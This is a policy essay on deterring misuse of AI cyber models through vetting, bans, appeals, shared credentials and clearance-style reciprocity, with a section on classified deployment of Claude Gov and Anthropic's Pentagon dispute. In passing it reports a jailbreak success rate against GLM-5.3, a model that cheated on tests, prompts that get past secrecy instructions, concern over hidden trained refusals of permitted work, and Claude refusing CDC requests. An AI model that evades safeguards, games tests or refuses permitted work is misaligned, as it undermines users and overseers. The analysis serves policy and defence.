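Suppose a broker offers $10,000 for a working attack on a company's network, and anyone who accepts has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The loss must then exceed $50,000 to deter them. The figures in the table are invented, except the clearance holder's loss, which assumes a pay premium of $20,000 a year (within the range above) for 15 years.

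| Person | Cost of detection | Loss | Loss × 20 per cent | Does the threat deter? | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Top Secret clearance holder | Pay premium, ignoring prison | $300,000 | $60,000 | Yes | 3% |
| Salaried tester, account closed | Finding another tool | $2,000 | $400 | No | Over 100% |
| Salaried tester, employer told | Dismissal and a long job search | $80,000 | $16,000 | Yes | 13% |
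| Independent researcher | A few months' earnings | $30,000 | $6,000 | No | 33% |
| Criminal with a bought account | Buying another account | $500 | $100 | No | Over 100% |

Nearly all of the deterrent for the salaried tester comes from the employer. If the AI company closed the account without telling the employer, the tester would keep the job and most of the broker's money. The independent researcher has no employer to fear but may depend on the tool for income, so the threat of a ban could deter misuse if detection were more likely. The criminal would accept the broker's offer even if detection were certain.

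Deterrence by loss of a clearance fits people who want money. Edward Snowden gave up a well-paid job and has lived in Russia since 2013, so the prospect of such losses evidently didn't deter him. Fear of losing a clearance can also backfire, as it did with Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer in debt.

### Detection matters more than severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the loss, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of detection. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much stronger evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters people than that longer sentences do. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime and policing, so it may not fully apply to hacking, where offenders often work from another country.

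If it does carry over, AI companies have an advantage, because they can examine every request. Doubling the independent researcher's chance of detection to 40 per cent would raise the expected loss to $12,000, more than the broker's offer. But users have to believe that detection is likely. A company could tell approved users that it compares their requests with a list of agreed targets, without revealing how its software flags suspicious ones.

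Fast detection can also work on people whom no penalty would deter, because it reduces what they can expect to gain. If a criminal pays $500 for each account and would earn $10,000 from a working attack, buying accounts is profitable as long as more than one in twenty produces the attack before the company closes it, so the company would have to stop at least 95 per cent of them in time. That is demanding, but it depends on the company's own software and staff, whereas a bigger penalty works only if the criminal is found.

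### Models that nobody can ban you from

The independent researcher would lose much less if another model could do the same work. Open-weight models are the obvious substitute, since their makers can't revoke a user's access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap through most of 2025 at 6 to 10 months.

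More recently, Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, performs about as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch combines different tests from AISI's, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened again. By either estimate, a permanent ban leaves a user about half a year behind, though that gap may shrink or grow.

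The gap is smaller on some tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a reason to stress the danger of open weights. But the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, and that it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated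 its way to correct answers*).

Substitutes can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models at such attacks.

For the hardest targets, a ban still takes away capabilities that open models can't replace. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company. The strongest American models averaged 28.5. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*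 (2026)). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier. Even so, an intruder targeting a well-defended bank would lose more from a ban than one looking for small firms with unpatched servers.

Developers of open-weight models could also make them less useful to attackers. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained on that data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and the new model still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3. Anyone who kept a copy of an older model can also still use it.

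If an open-weight model could do most of the researcher's ordinary work, a ban might cost the researcher $5,000 instead of $30,000, which is less than a $10,000 gain from misuse even if detection were certain. The same substitute would also reduce the harm to an honest researcher whom a company bans by mistake.

### What companies publish about bans

A banned user can also open a new account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second.

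Anthropic doesn't explain the nearly eightfold rise. It might reflect more users, better detection, or people creating accounts in bulk. The figures count accounts, so a person with a hundred banned accounts would be counted a hundred times. They also don't show how many bans concerned hacking, or how many banned people came back. Anthropic and OpenAI publish case studies of groups they have banned, which help defenders recognise the methods but can't show how often bans work.

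The share of banned users whom a company linked to an earlier ban would be more informative, though it would miss those who returned undetected. A company could measure this better in a trusted access programme than on an ordinary chatbot, because it has checked users' identity documents. Those checks also make a ban harder to evade, since a banned user would need another person's identity, and perhaps that person's face for a live selfie, rather than just a new email address.

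### How a clearance holder can fight back

A penalty that can end a career needs a way to correct mistakes. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency that denies or revokes eligibility must give the person a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. The person can ask for the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold these procedures if providing them would damage national security.

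Contractors' employees have a fuller hearing, largely because of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance based on statements from people he could not question. Today the government sends the employee a statement of reasons, and the employee has 20 days to answer and ask for a hearing. Both sides can question witnesses before the administrative judge, and the losing side can take the case to the Appeal Board.

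The regular courts offer much less. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a civilian worker at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the reasons for the clearance decision. The board can check whether the job required a clearance and whether the agency followed its procedures. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the agencies responsible for secrets should be the ones to predict who might betray them.

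Since *Egan*, lower courts have refused to hear many discrimination claims that would require second-guessing a clearance decision. But in *Webster v. Doe*, decided later in 1988, the Supreme Court still let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims.

### Revocations that critics called retaliation

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Christopher Krebs, who ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency during Trump's first term. In the memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office to suppress conservative views and of falsely denying that the 2020 election had been rigged. Krebs had publicly called the election secure, and Trump had fired him within days.

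The memorandum also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the security firm SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether their access served the national interest. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order. Many security professionals called the order punishment for contradicting the president, and the memorandum contained no example of his colleagues mishandling secrets.

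Other revocations that year were similar. On his first day in office, Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter saying that the release of emails attributed to Hunter Biden looked like a Russian operation. He accused the signatories of coordinating with the Biden campaign. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, revoked 37 more clearances, alleging that their holders had politicised or leaked intelligence.

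The government argued that courts could not review such decisions, but some judges did. In March 2025 Trump ordered that Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and others lose their access, saying it was no longer in the national interest. In December a federal judge, Amir Ali, temporarily barred the government from applying the order to Zaid, but left it free to revoke his clearance through the ordinary process for ordinary reasons. Other district judges struck down orders against four law firms that had included suspending their staff's clearances.

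Arbitrary penalties are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because a threat deters only if misconduct makes the penalty more likely. In the earlier example, a salaried tester who misused access faced a 20 per cent chance of dismissal and an $80,000 loss. If innocent testers had a 10 per cent chance of the same dismissal, misuse would add only 10 percentage points to the risk, or $8,000 in expected loss, which is less than the broker's $10,000.

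### Appeals against an AI ban

Someone banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form, which the company says it will answer "as soon as we can". OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a Daybreak refusal. European users of either company may have a right to a human review under the GDPR.

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the number appealed. In the previous six months it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post citing the company's figures. Some decisions may concern appeals from an earlier period. If 11 per cent of all 11.4 million bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, because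 people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign site, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence". A form may be enough for someone with a cheap subscription, who can switch to a competitor the same day. It is less adequate for a freelance tester whose clients expect results from a restricted model, or for a firm whose employees all lose access because of one person's requests. The blog post says that bans can cut off whole organisations, but it is on a personal blog and its examples may be unusual.

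An AI company could require more review before imposing more serious penalties. If a tester's requests don't match the agreed targets, it could suspend that person's access immediately, as agencies can suspend a clearance, and leave colleagues' access in place unless the evidence implicates them too. The tester would then see the flagged requests and have a few days to produce the client's permission. The company would tell the employer only after a staff member had read the reply and someone outside the abuse team had considered any appeal. Telling the employer earlier might be justified if an attack were under way, but a mistaken accusation could get an innocent tester fired.

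## Could one AI company accept another's vetting?

A tester who has passed Anthropic's checks must start again at OpenAI, and one whom Anthropic has banned can apply to OpenAI, which may never learn of the ban. Government agencies have long had a similar problem with one another's clearances. They address it through reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's vetting decision without repeating it.

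### The five-day rule

The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called agencies' reluctance to accept each other's clearances one of the system's "most vexatious aspects". That November the Director of National Intelligence signed Security Executive Agent Directive 7, *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (ODNI, 2018). An agency that takes on someone with a clearance must now accept the existing investigation and decision if they meet or exceed the level it needs. It can't demand a new questionnaire, repeat the checks or reconsider the old file, but it may ask what has changed since the last questionnaire and look into the changes. It must decide within five business days.

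The agency first looks the person up in shared databases. Scattered Castles serves the intelligence agencies, another system serves the Department of War, and a third serves most other agencies. An agency may refuse reciprocity if:

- officials have learned something new that might disqualify the person
- the last investigation is more than seven years old
- the earlier approval came with a warning, condition or other exception
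- the Bond Amendment applies and the post involves compartmented, special access or nuclear weapons information
- the Director of National Intelligence has approved extra requirements for that agency
- the clearance is temporary, limited or for one occasion
- another agency has denied, suspended or revoked the person's eligibility.

The seven-year limit made sense when agencies repeated investigations. Now that agencies have nearly stopped repeating them, many good clearances will be older than that, so the rule works only if the Director makes exceptions for people in continuous vetting, as the directive permits.

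Refusals carry over between agencies, as approvals do. Someone who loses eligibility should normally stay ineligible everywhere for at least a year. The Director settles disputes between agencies, and applicants can't go to court to enforce the directive.

The five-day limit also excludes polygraphs, extra checks, hiring formalities and the wait for the old file, which the other agency has ten business days to send. A person could wait a month even if the new agency met its deadline. The directive covers only eligibility, so the new agency still decides whether to hire the person and what the person needs to know.

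### Why agencies still repeat the work

In January 2024 GAO published a survey of 31 agencies from different parts of the government, which were not a representative sample. Seventeen said they sometimes distrusted other agencies' clearance processes, though 12 of the 17 said this rarely affected their decisions. The true number may be higher, since refusing reciprocity out of distrust breaks the rule and agencies may be reluctant to admit it. One respondent objected that some agencies grant access to compartmented information without requiring a clean polygraph result. Another thought agencies applied the guidelines inconsistently. Agencies that distrusted another's process asked for a new polygraph, a new interview or more investigation.

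Bad records were a more common problem. Of the 31 agencies, 28 had found incomplete information in the databases, and 19 of those found it at least sometimes. Twenty-two called poor records their greatest difficulty. Two couldn't use Scattered Castles because it can be opened only in specially secured rooms, which they didn't have. Thirty of the 31 said they contacted other agencies to make these decisions, although ODNI maintained that they didn't need to.

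Of the 109 contractors with recent experience of reciprocity, 66 were satisfied. Their main complaint was poor communication about delays. Of the 48 who answered a question about delays, 40 said that agencies rarely or never told them what was happening. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry group, has also complained that some agencies judge the same investigation twice, once for Top Secret and again for SCI. According to Government Executive (2024), INSA estimated in 2019 that problems with reciprocity and adjudication could be wasting 90,000 years of contractors' labour, worth more than $8 billion. The estimate doesn't separate the two causes, and contractors have an interest in a high figure.

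Nobody knows how often agencies grant reciprocity. ODNI first gave GAO fiscal 2019 figures from 16 agencies, then found ten months later that 43 agencies had reported. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined clearance data from seven agencies and found more than 60 per cent of it unreliable.

The Trusted Workforce reform's version of reciprocity, called Transfer of Trust, applies when someone already vetted moves to a new organisation at the same or a lower level of vetting. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 a transfer took up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council, but that figure covers only moves within the Department of War, where organisations share records and most adjudicators. There is no government-wide figure yet.

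DCSA is merging unclassified vetting records into a single repository. It expected to close the gaps that affect Transfer of Trust by September 2026. However, ODNI officials told GAO that the intelligence agencies did not plan to use the new system, so Scattered Castles would remain separate from the repository. The Performance Accountability Council also wants agencies to reuse fingerprints and forms already on file.

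Agencies sometimes have good reason to reject each other's vetting. OPM officials gave GAO the example of a person with a criminal record who is fit for an ordinary post but not for one in law enforcement. An AI company's approval also covers a particular use. If Anthropic trusts a customer to analyse malware, it doesn't follow that OpenAI should trust them to write attacks.

### What AI companies share today

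Reciprocity depends on four conditions, none of which AI companies yet meet.

| Condition | Clearance system | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| One standard | Thirteen guidelines and common investigation tiers | Each company writes its own rules and tiers |
| One investigator | DCSA does 95 per cent of investigations | Each company does its own review, sometimes with an outside identity firm |
| One record | Three databases, two of which DCSA plans to replace with one | No shared record of approvals or bans announced |
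| One authority | The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes | None |

Agencies that meet most of these conditions still turn away one another's staff, so AI companies should expect to do worse.

The nearest thing to reciprocity in 2026 is within a single company. An organisation that OpenAI approves for Daybreak through its programming interface doesn't have to apply again to use it in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI also offers some Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. As of late November, OpenAI's rules didn't mention accepting another company's approval, and the company said it reviewed requests itself. A cloud service that sells several companies' models to the same customers would be a natural place for a shared check, because it already knows who is paying. No cloud service appears to have announced one for cyber access.

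The companies could share part of the vetting without agreeing on whom to trust. If Anthropic has confirmed a testing firm's registration and its staff's certificates, OpenAI would learn little by confirming them again. OpenAI would still have to decide whether those facts justify access to its own models.

### A credential that the user carries

One way to share checked facts is to give the user a signed digital record of them. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published the second version of a standard for such credentials in 2025. Applied to a penetration tester, it could work like this:

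1. An issuer, such as a professional body or an identity firm, checks the tester's passport, employer and qualifications.
2. The tester's phone or security key creates a pair of linked codes. The private one never leaves the device, and the issuer receives the public one.
3. The issuer writes a statement of what it checked and when, ties it to the public code and signs it with a private code of its own. The tester keeps the result.
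4. When the tester applies to an AI company, the company sends a random number for the device to sign. A correct signature shows that the tester holds the device and hasn't just copied someone else's credential.
5. The company uses the issuer's public code to confirm that the statement is genuine and unaltered.
6. The company looks up the credential on a list of withdrawn ones that the issuer publishes.

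The issuer takes no part in steps four and five, so it needn't learn which AI companies the tester uses. Step six doesn't reveal this to the issuer either if the company downloads the whole list of withdrawn credentials.

The last step matters most for security. An AI company that downloaded the list once a day could let a thief use a stolen device for hours after its owner reported it stolen. For the strongest models, the company should check the list at every login. The NSA missed the marker on Snowden's record because it checked only once.

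The AI company must also decide which issuers to trust, audit them as it would an outside identity firm, and drop bad ones. Anyone who stole an issuer's signing code could approve as many testers as they liked.

### Approval without a name

A tester may not want every AI company to know their employer or clients. The simplest protection is selective disclosure, where the issuer signs each fact so that the tester can reveal it separately. The tester then shows the company only "approved for authorised testing" and the expiry date.

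That hides the tester's name, but if the tester shows the same signature to two AI companies, the companies can compare records and see that they have the same customer. The tester can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets them prove they hold a valid signature without revealing it. The proof looks different each time, so the companies can't match the proofs.

But companies can't ban someone who looks new at every visit. The tester's device could therefore use a secret in the credential and the company's name to calculate a fixed alias for each company. The tester would have one alias at OpenAI and a different one at Anthropic. If OpenAI banned the tester's alias, the tester could not return with a new account unless they obtained another credential, and Anthropic would not learn of the ban.

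For a ban to follow the tester to Anthropic, someone would need the power to link the two aliases. An independent body could hold that power and use it only after reviewing the evidence. The tester would then have to trust that body, and a government might order it to reveal more.

Anonymity would suit low tiers better than high ones. Someone who wants help analysing malware could reasonably stay anonymous. If a tester wants help attacking a hospital's network, the AI company should know the tester's employer and call the hospital, and the requests would probably reveal both anyway. An unusual combination of facts can also identify someone, for example if only one tester in Estonia has a certificate in power station security.

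### What happens when one decision counts everywhere

One shared check costs less than several separate ones, but its mistakes affect every company that accepts it. Suppose five AI companies offer similar cyber models, and 100,000 people, including 50 attackers, apply to all five. Each check has the error rates of the sensitive polygraph test and costs $140, DCSA's price for a National Agency Check. The table compares separate checks with one shared issuer, and with two rival issuers where anyone the first refuses applies to the second.

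| | Five separate checks | One shared issuer | Two rival issuers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attackers who get in somewhere | 34 | 10 | 18 |
| Innocent people refused everywhere | About 10 | About 16,000 | About 2,560 |
| Cost of checks | $70 million | $14 million | $16 million |

If the five companies vet users separately, most attackers are eventually approved by at least one of them, as is nearly every innocent person. If all five rely on one issuer, far fewer attackers are approved, but those who are can use all five companies' models, and about 16,000 innocent people can't use any of them.

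These sums treat the companies' mistakes as unrelated. But an honest applicant with an odd history would look odd to all five, and a good forged passport might fool all five, so the real difference is probably smaller. Two issuers still look better than one, because they would cost little more and give a wrongly refused person a second chance.

A shared credential would also help small AI companies and freelance researchers. A small company can't afford to investigate its users, so without a shared credential it might have to either refuse all cyber requests or allow them from anyone. A freelance researcher would have to hand over a passport only once, instead of to each company, which would leave fewer copies to steal.

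Sharing bans is riskier than sharing approvals. Some bans are mistakes, as appeals against Anthropic's bans show, and a mistaken ban that spread to every company would do much more harm than one that closed a single account. Companies could adopt the approach of Directive 7's first exception, which lets an agency re-examine a person when it gets new information but doesn't require it to refuse them. If Anthropic banned a user, for example, it would send OpenAI the date and reason, and OpenAI would pause any restricted access the user had and do its own review. The notice would expire after a fixed time, and Anthropic would withdraw it if the user won an appeal.

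### The brokers' register

American stockbrokers already have a shared record of this kind. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises, runs the Central Registration Depository, a database that covers more than 600,000 people. A firm that hires a broker files a form listing the person's past jobs, criminal record, customer complaints and disciplinary cases, and submits their fingerprints. When the broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file another form giving the reason. The next firm reads the record before hiring, and the public can see much of it on a free website, BrokerCheck.

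The register meets three of the four conditions, with standard forms and exams, one record and one authority. It doesn't meet the fourth, a single investigator, because each firm must check its own recruits. The firm gets a recruit's history from the register and, within limits, makes its own decision.

That freedom makes the register a weaker penalty. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, covers American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. Advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Some firms evidently read a bad record and hired the person anyway, and an AI company short of customers might likewise accept a user with a bad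 record.

Disputes also arise over the record itself. Brokers have sued former employers for defamation over the reasons given for their departure, which encourages firms to write as little as possible. Brokers can also ask arbitrators and courts to remove complaints, and critics say this process has erased true ones. AI companies that shared bans would face the same disputes, and would need to agree on a list of reasons, such as "attacked a target without permission", and back each one with evidence.

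Two features of the brokers' system would not carry over to AI. Brokers generally can't sell securities to the public without registering, but a banned AI user can still download an open-weight model. Copying the brokers' public website would also be a mistake, because a list of approved users would attract thieves.

The brokers' arrangement is safer under competition law than a joint blacklist. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, even though the exchange had a legal duty to police its members. AI companies have no such duty. If the leading companies agreed to refuse anyone one of them had banned, a security firm that lost its business could accuse them of an illegal boycott, especially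 if it competed with one of them. The companies would face less legal risk if they exchanged facts, let the firm see and challenge them, and each made its own decision.

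## How are frontier models given to cleared users on classified networks?

Customers of a trusted access programme use models that run on the AI company's servers. The American government also runs frontier models on its own classified networks, where every user already has a clearance. The company therefore doesn't need to vet these users, but it also can't see what they do.

### From one supplier to several

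US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the government, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of War signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

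One of those platforms was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts used it to call up satellite images and drone footage, and passed these to language models that helped identify targets and write summaries for commanders, according to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, which relays a BBC report.

After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the department turned to other suppliers. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. By September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and Maven's users had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by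 October*). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon has since said that it no longer uses Claude, though the BBC's sources said that Claude was still supporting operations related to Iran a week earlier.

The department's general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, is separate and offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to staff across the department. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the military's ChatGPT is approved for unclassified work.

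In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so the agreements signed in May should include that term, though some may add limits. OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

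### A copy that its maker can't reach

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test its security and evaluate it by comparing its answers with human ones on prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model, which the government tests before replacing the old one.

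Anyone who maintains the system on a classified network needs a clearance, as Snowden and Teixeira did for similar work. An AI company must therefore employ cleared support staff or rely on a contractor's, and it needs a facility clearance to get its own staff cleared.

Usage records stay inside the network too. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block requests. The monitor helps only if government staff read the scores and follow up on them.

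| | Model on its maker's servers | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read requests | The AI company, unless it has agreed not to keep them | The government and its contractors |
| What can stop a request | The model's training and the company's filters | The model's training |
| Who can switch the model off | The AI company | The government |
| How the model changes | When the company chooses | When the government accepts a new model |
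| What enforces the usage policy | Filters, bans and the contract | The contract |

The safeguards are also looser. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Ordinary safeguards can interfere with official work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement to suit the agency's work.

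### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

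The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military operates within the law. Michael said Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, and that this would be a serious handicap in combat. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that "military authority and operational control" did not belong to a tech company, MeriTalk reported.

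On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws that let the department exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

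Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

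The majority on the federal appeals court in Washington said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

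By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority instead relied on the company's control over training and future updates. This worry has some basis, because testers find a hidden refusal only if they try the right task. But it applies to every supplier whose model the government can't fully inspect, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model.

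For now, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

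### Mythos and the cyber agencies

Parts of the government kept seeking Anthropic's strongest cyber model during the dispute. Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April, and news outlets soon reported that the NSA had begun using it. Lin asked why the government would work on such projects with a company it believed to be a dangerous saboteur.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June but had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Within days, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two newer Anthropic models. Axios pointed out that the government was now treating Anthropic as too dangerous for either the government or foreigners to use.

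The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency, which has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models, wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The ruling in Washington may have ended the NSA's use of Mythos, because the agency is part of the Department of War. CISA can still use the model under the ruling because it belongs to a different department.

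### When a model knows more than its user may

A classified network holds many compartments, and few people have access to all of them. A model that has material from several compartments could reveal secrets from one to a user approved only for another. The risk depends on how the material reaches the model.

If engineers train a model on reports from a classified compartment, traces of those reports become part of the model. The network can block a user from a particular file, but not from the part of the model that learned from it. Instructing the model not to reveal the reports' contents is a weak defence because users may find wording that gets past the instruction.

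The safer method is retrieval, in which the documents stay in a separate store and software looks up relevant passages for each question. The access check then works like this:

1. The software identifies the user and the compartments that the user may see.
2. It searches only the documents in those compartments.
3. It gives the best matches to the model along with the question.
4. The model answers, and the software clears the passages from its working memory before anyone else uses it.

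The system must check a user's access before it gives the model any documents. One copy of the model can then serve people with different access, because a deployed model like Claude Gov doesn't learn from what they type. Saved conversations need the same protection as the documents, since a log of everyone's questions would contain secrets from every compartment.

Retrieval checks are also only as good as the permissions they copy. Teixeira's account could open intelligence that he had no reason to read. An assistant with the same permissions would have found and summarised it for him.

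**Separate copies** solve the problem for models trained on compartmented material, but with ten compartments there are 1,023 possible combinations of access, and no agency would train a model for each. It could train one model per compartment instead, but an analyst approved for three would have to question three models and combine the answers herself, losing much of the benefit of using AI to connect facts.

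**Marking outputs** protects an answer after it leaves the model. The software can give each answer the highest classification of any passage the model received, and list every compartment those passages came from. This will often restrict an answer too much, since one irrelevant passage from another compartment would keep out colleagues approved for all the rest.

The same rule can also restrict an answer too little. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security division, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which military units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, and that assessment would be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. Human analysts can make such inferences too, but a model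 can make them for any user who asks.

A person or another program would therefore have to judge the answer itself. The Pentagon ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools in October 2026, and the Air Force must deploy a limited version within 180 days. If the pilot works, the tool will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force has acknowledged that the current manual system has high error rates and often overclassifies information, so software may not need to be very accurate to improve on it. But a program that compares an answer with existing classification decisions could still miss a secret that nobody has classified yet.

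### Permission to know and permission to attack

DCSA granted Anthropic its facility clearance while the two restrictions were in force, and Hegseth later called the company a national security risk because of those restrictions. The clearance process assesses whether a company can protect secrets, so it could not settle who should decide how the military uses its product.

A personal clearance has a similar limit. Suppose two NSA analysts both have Top Secret clearances and access to the same AI model. One belongs to a team with orders to break into a foreign military's network, and the other writes reports on that country's economy. If the second analyst used the model to break into the same network, the clearance would be no defence. The authority to break in comes from law and from orders given under it, which can cover as little as one target for one week, even though a clearance can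 last for years.

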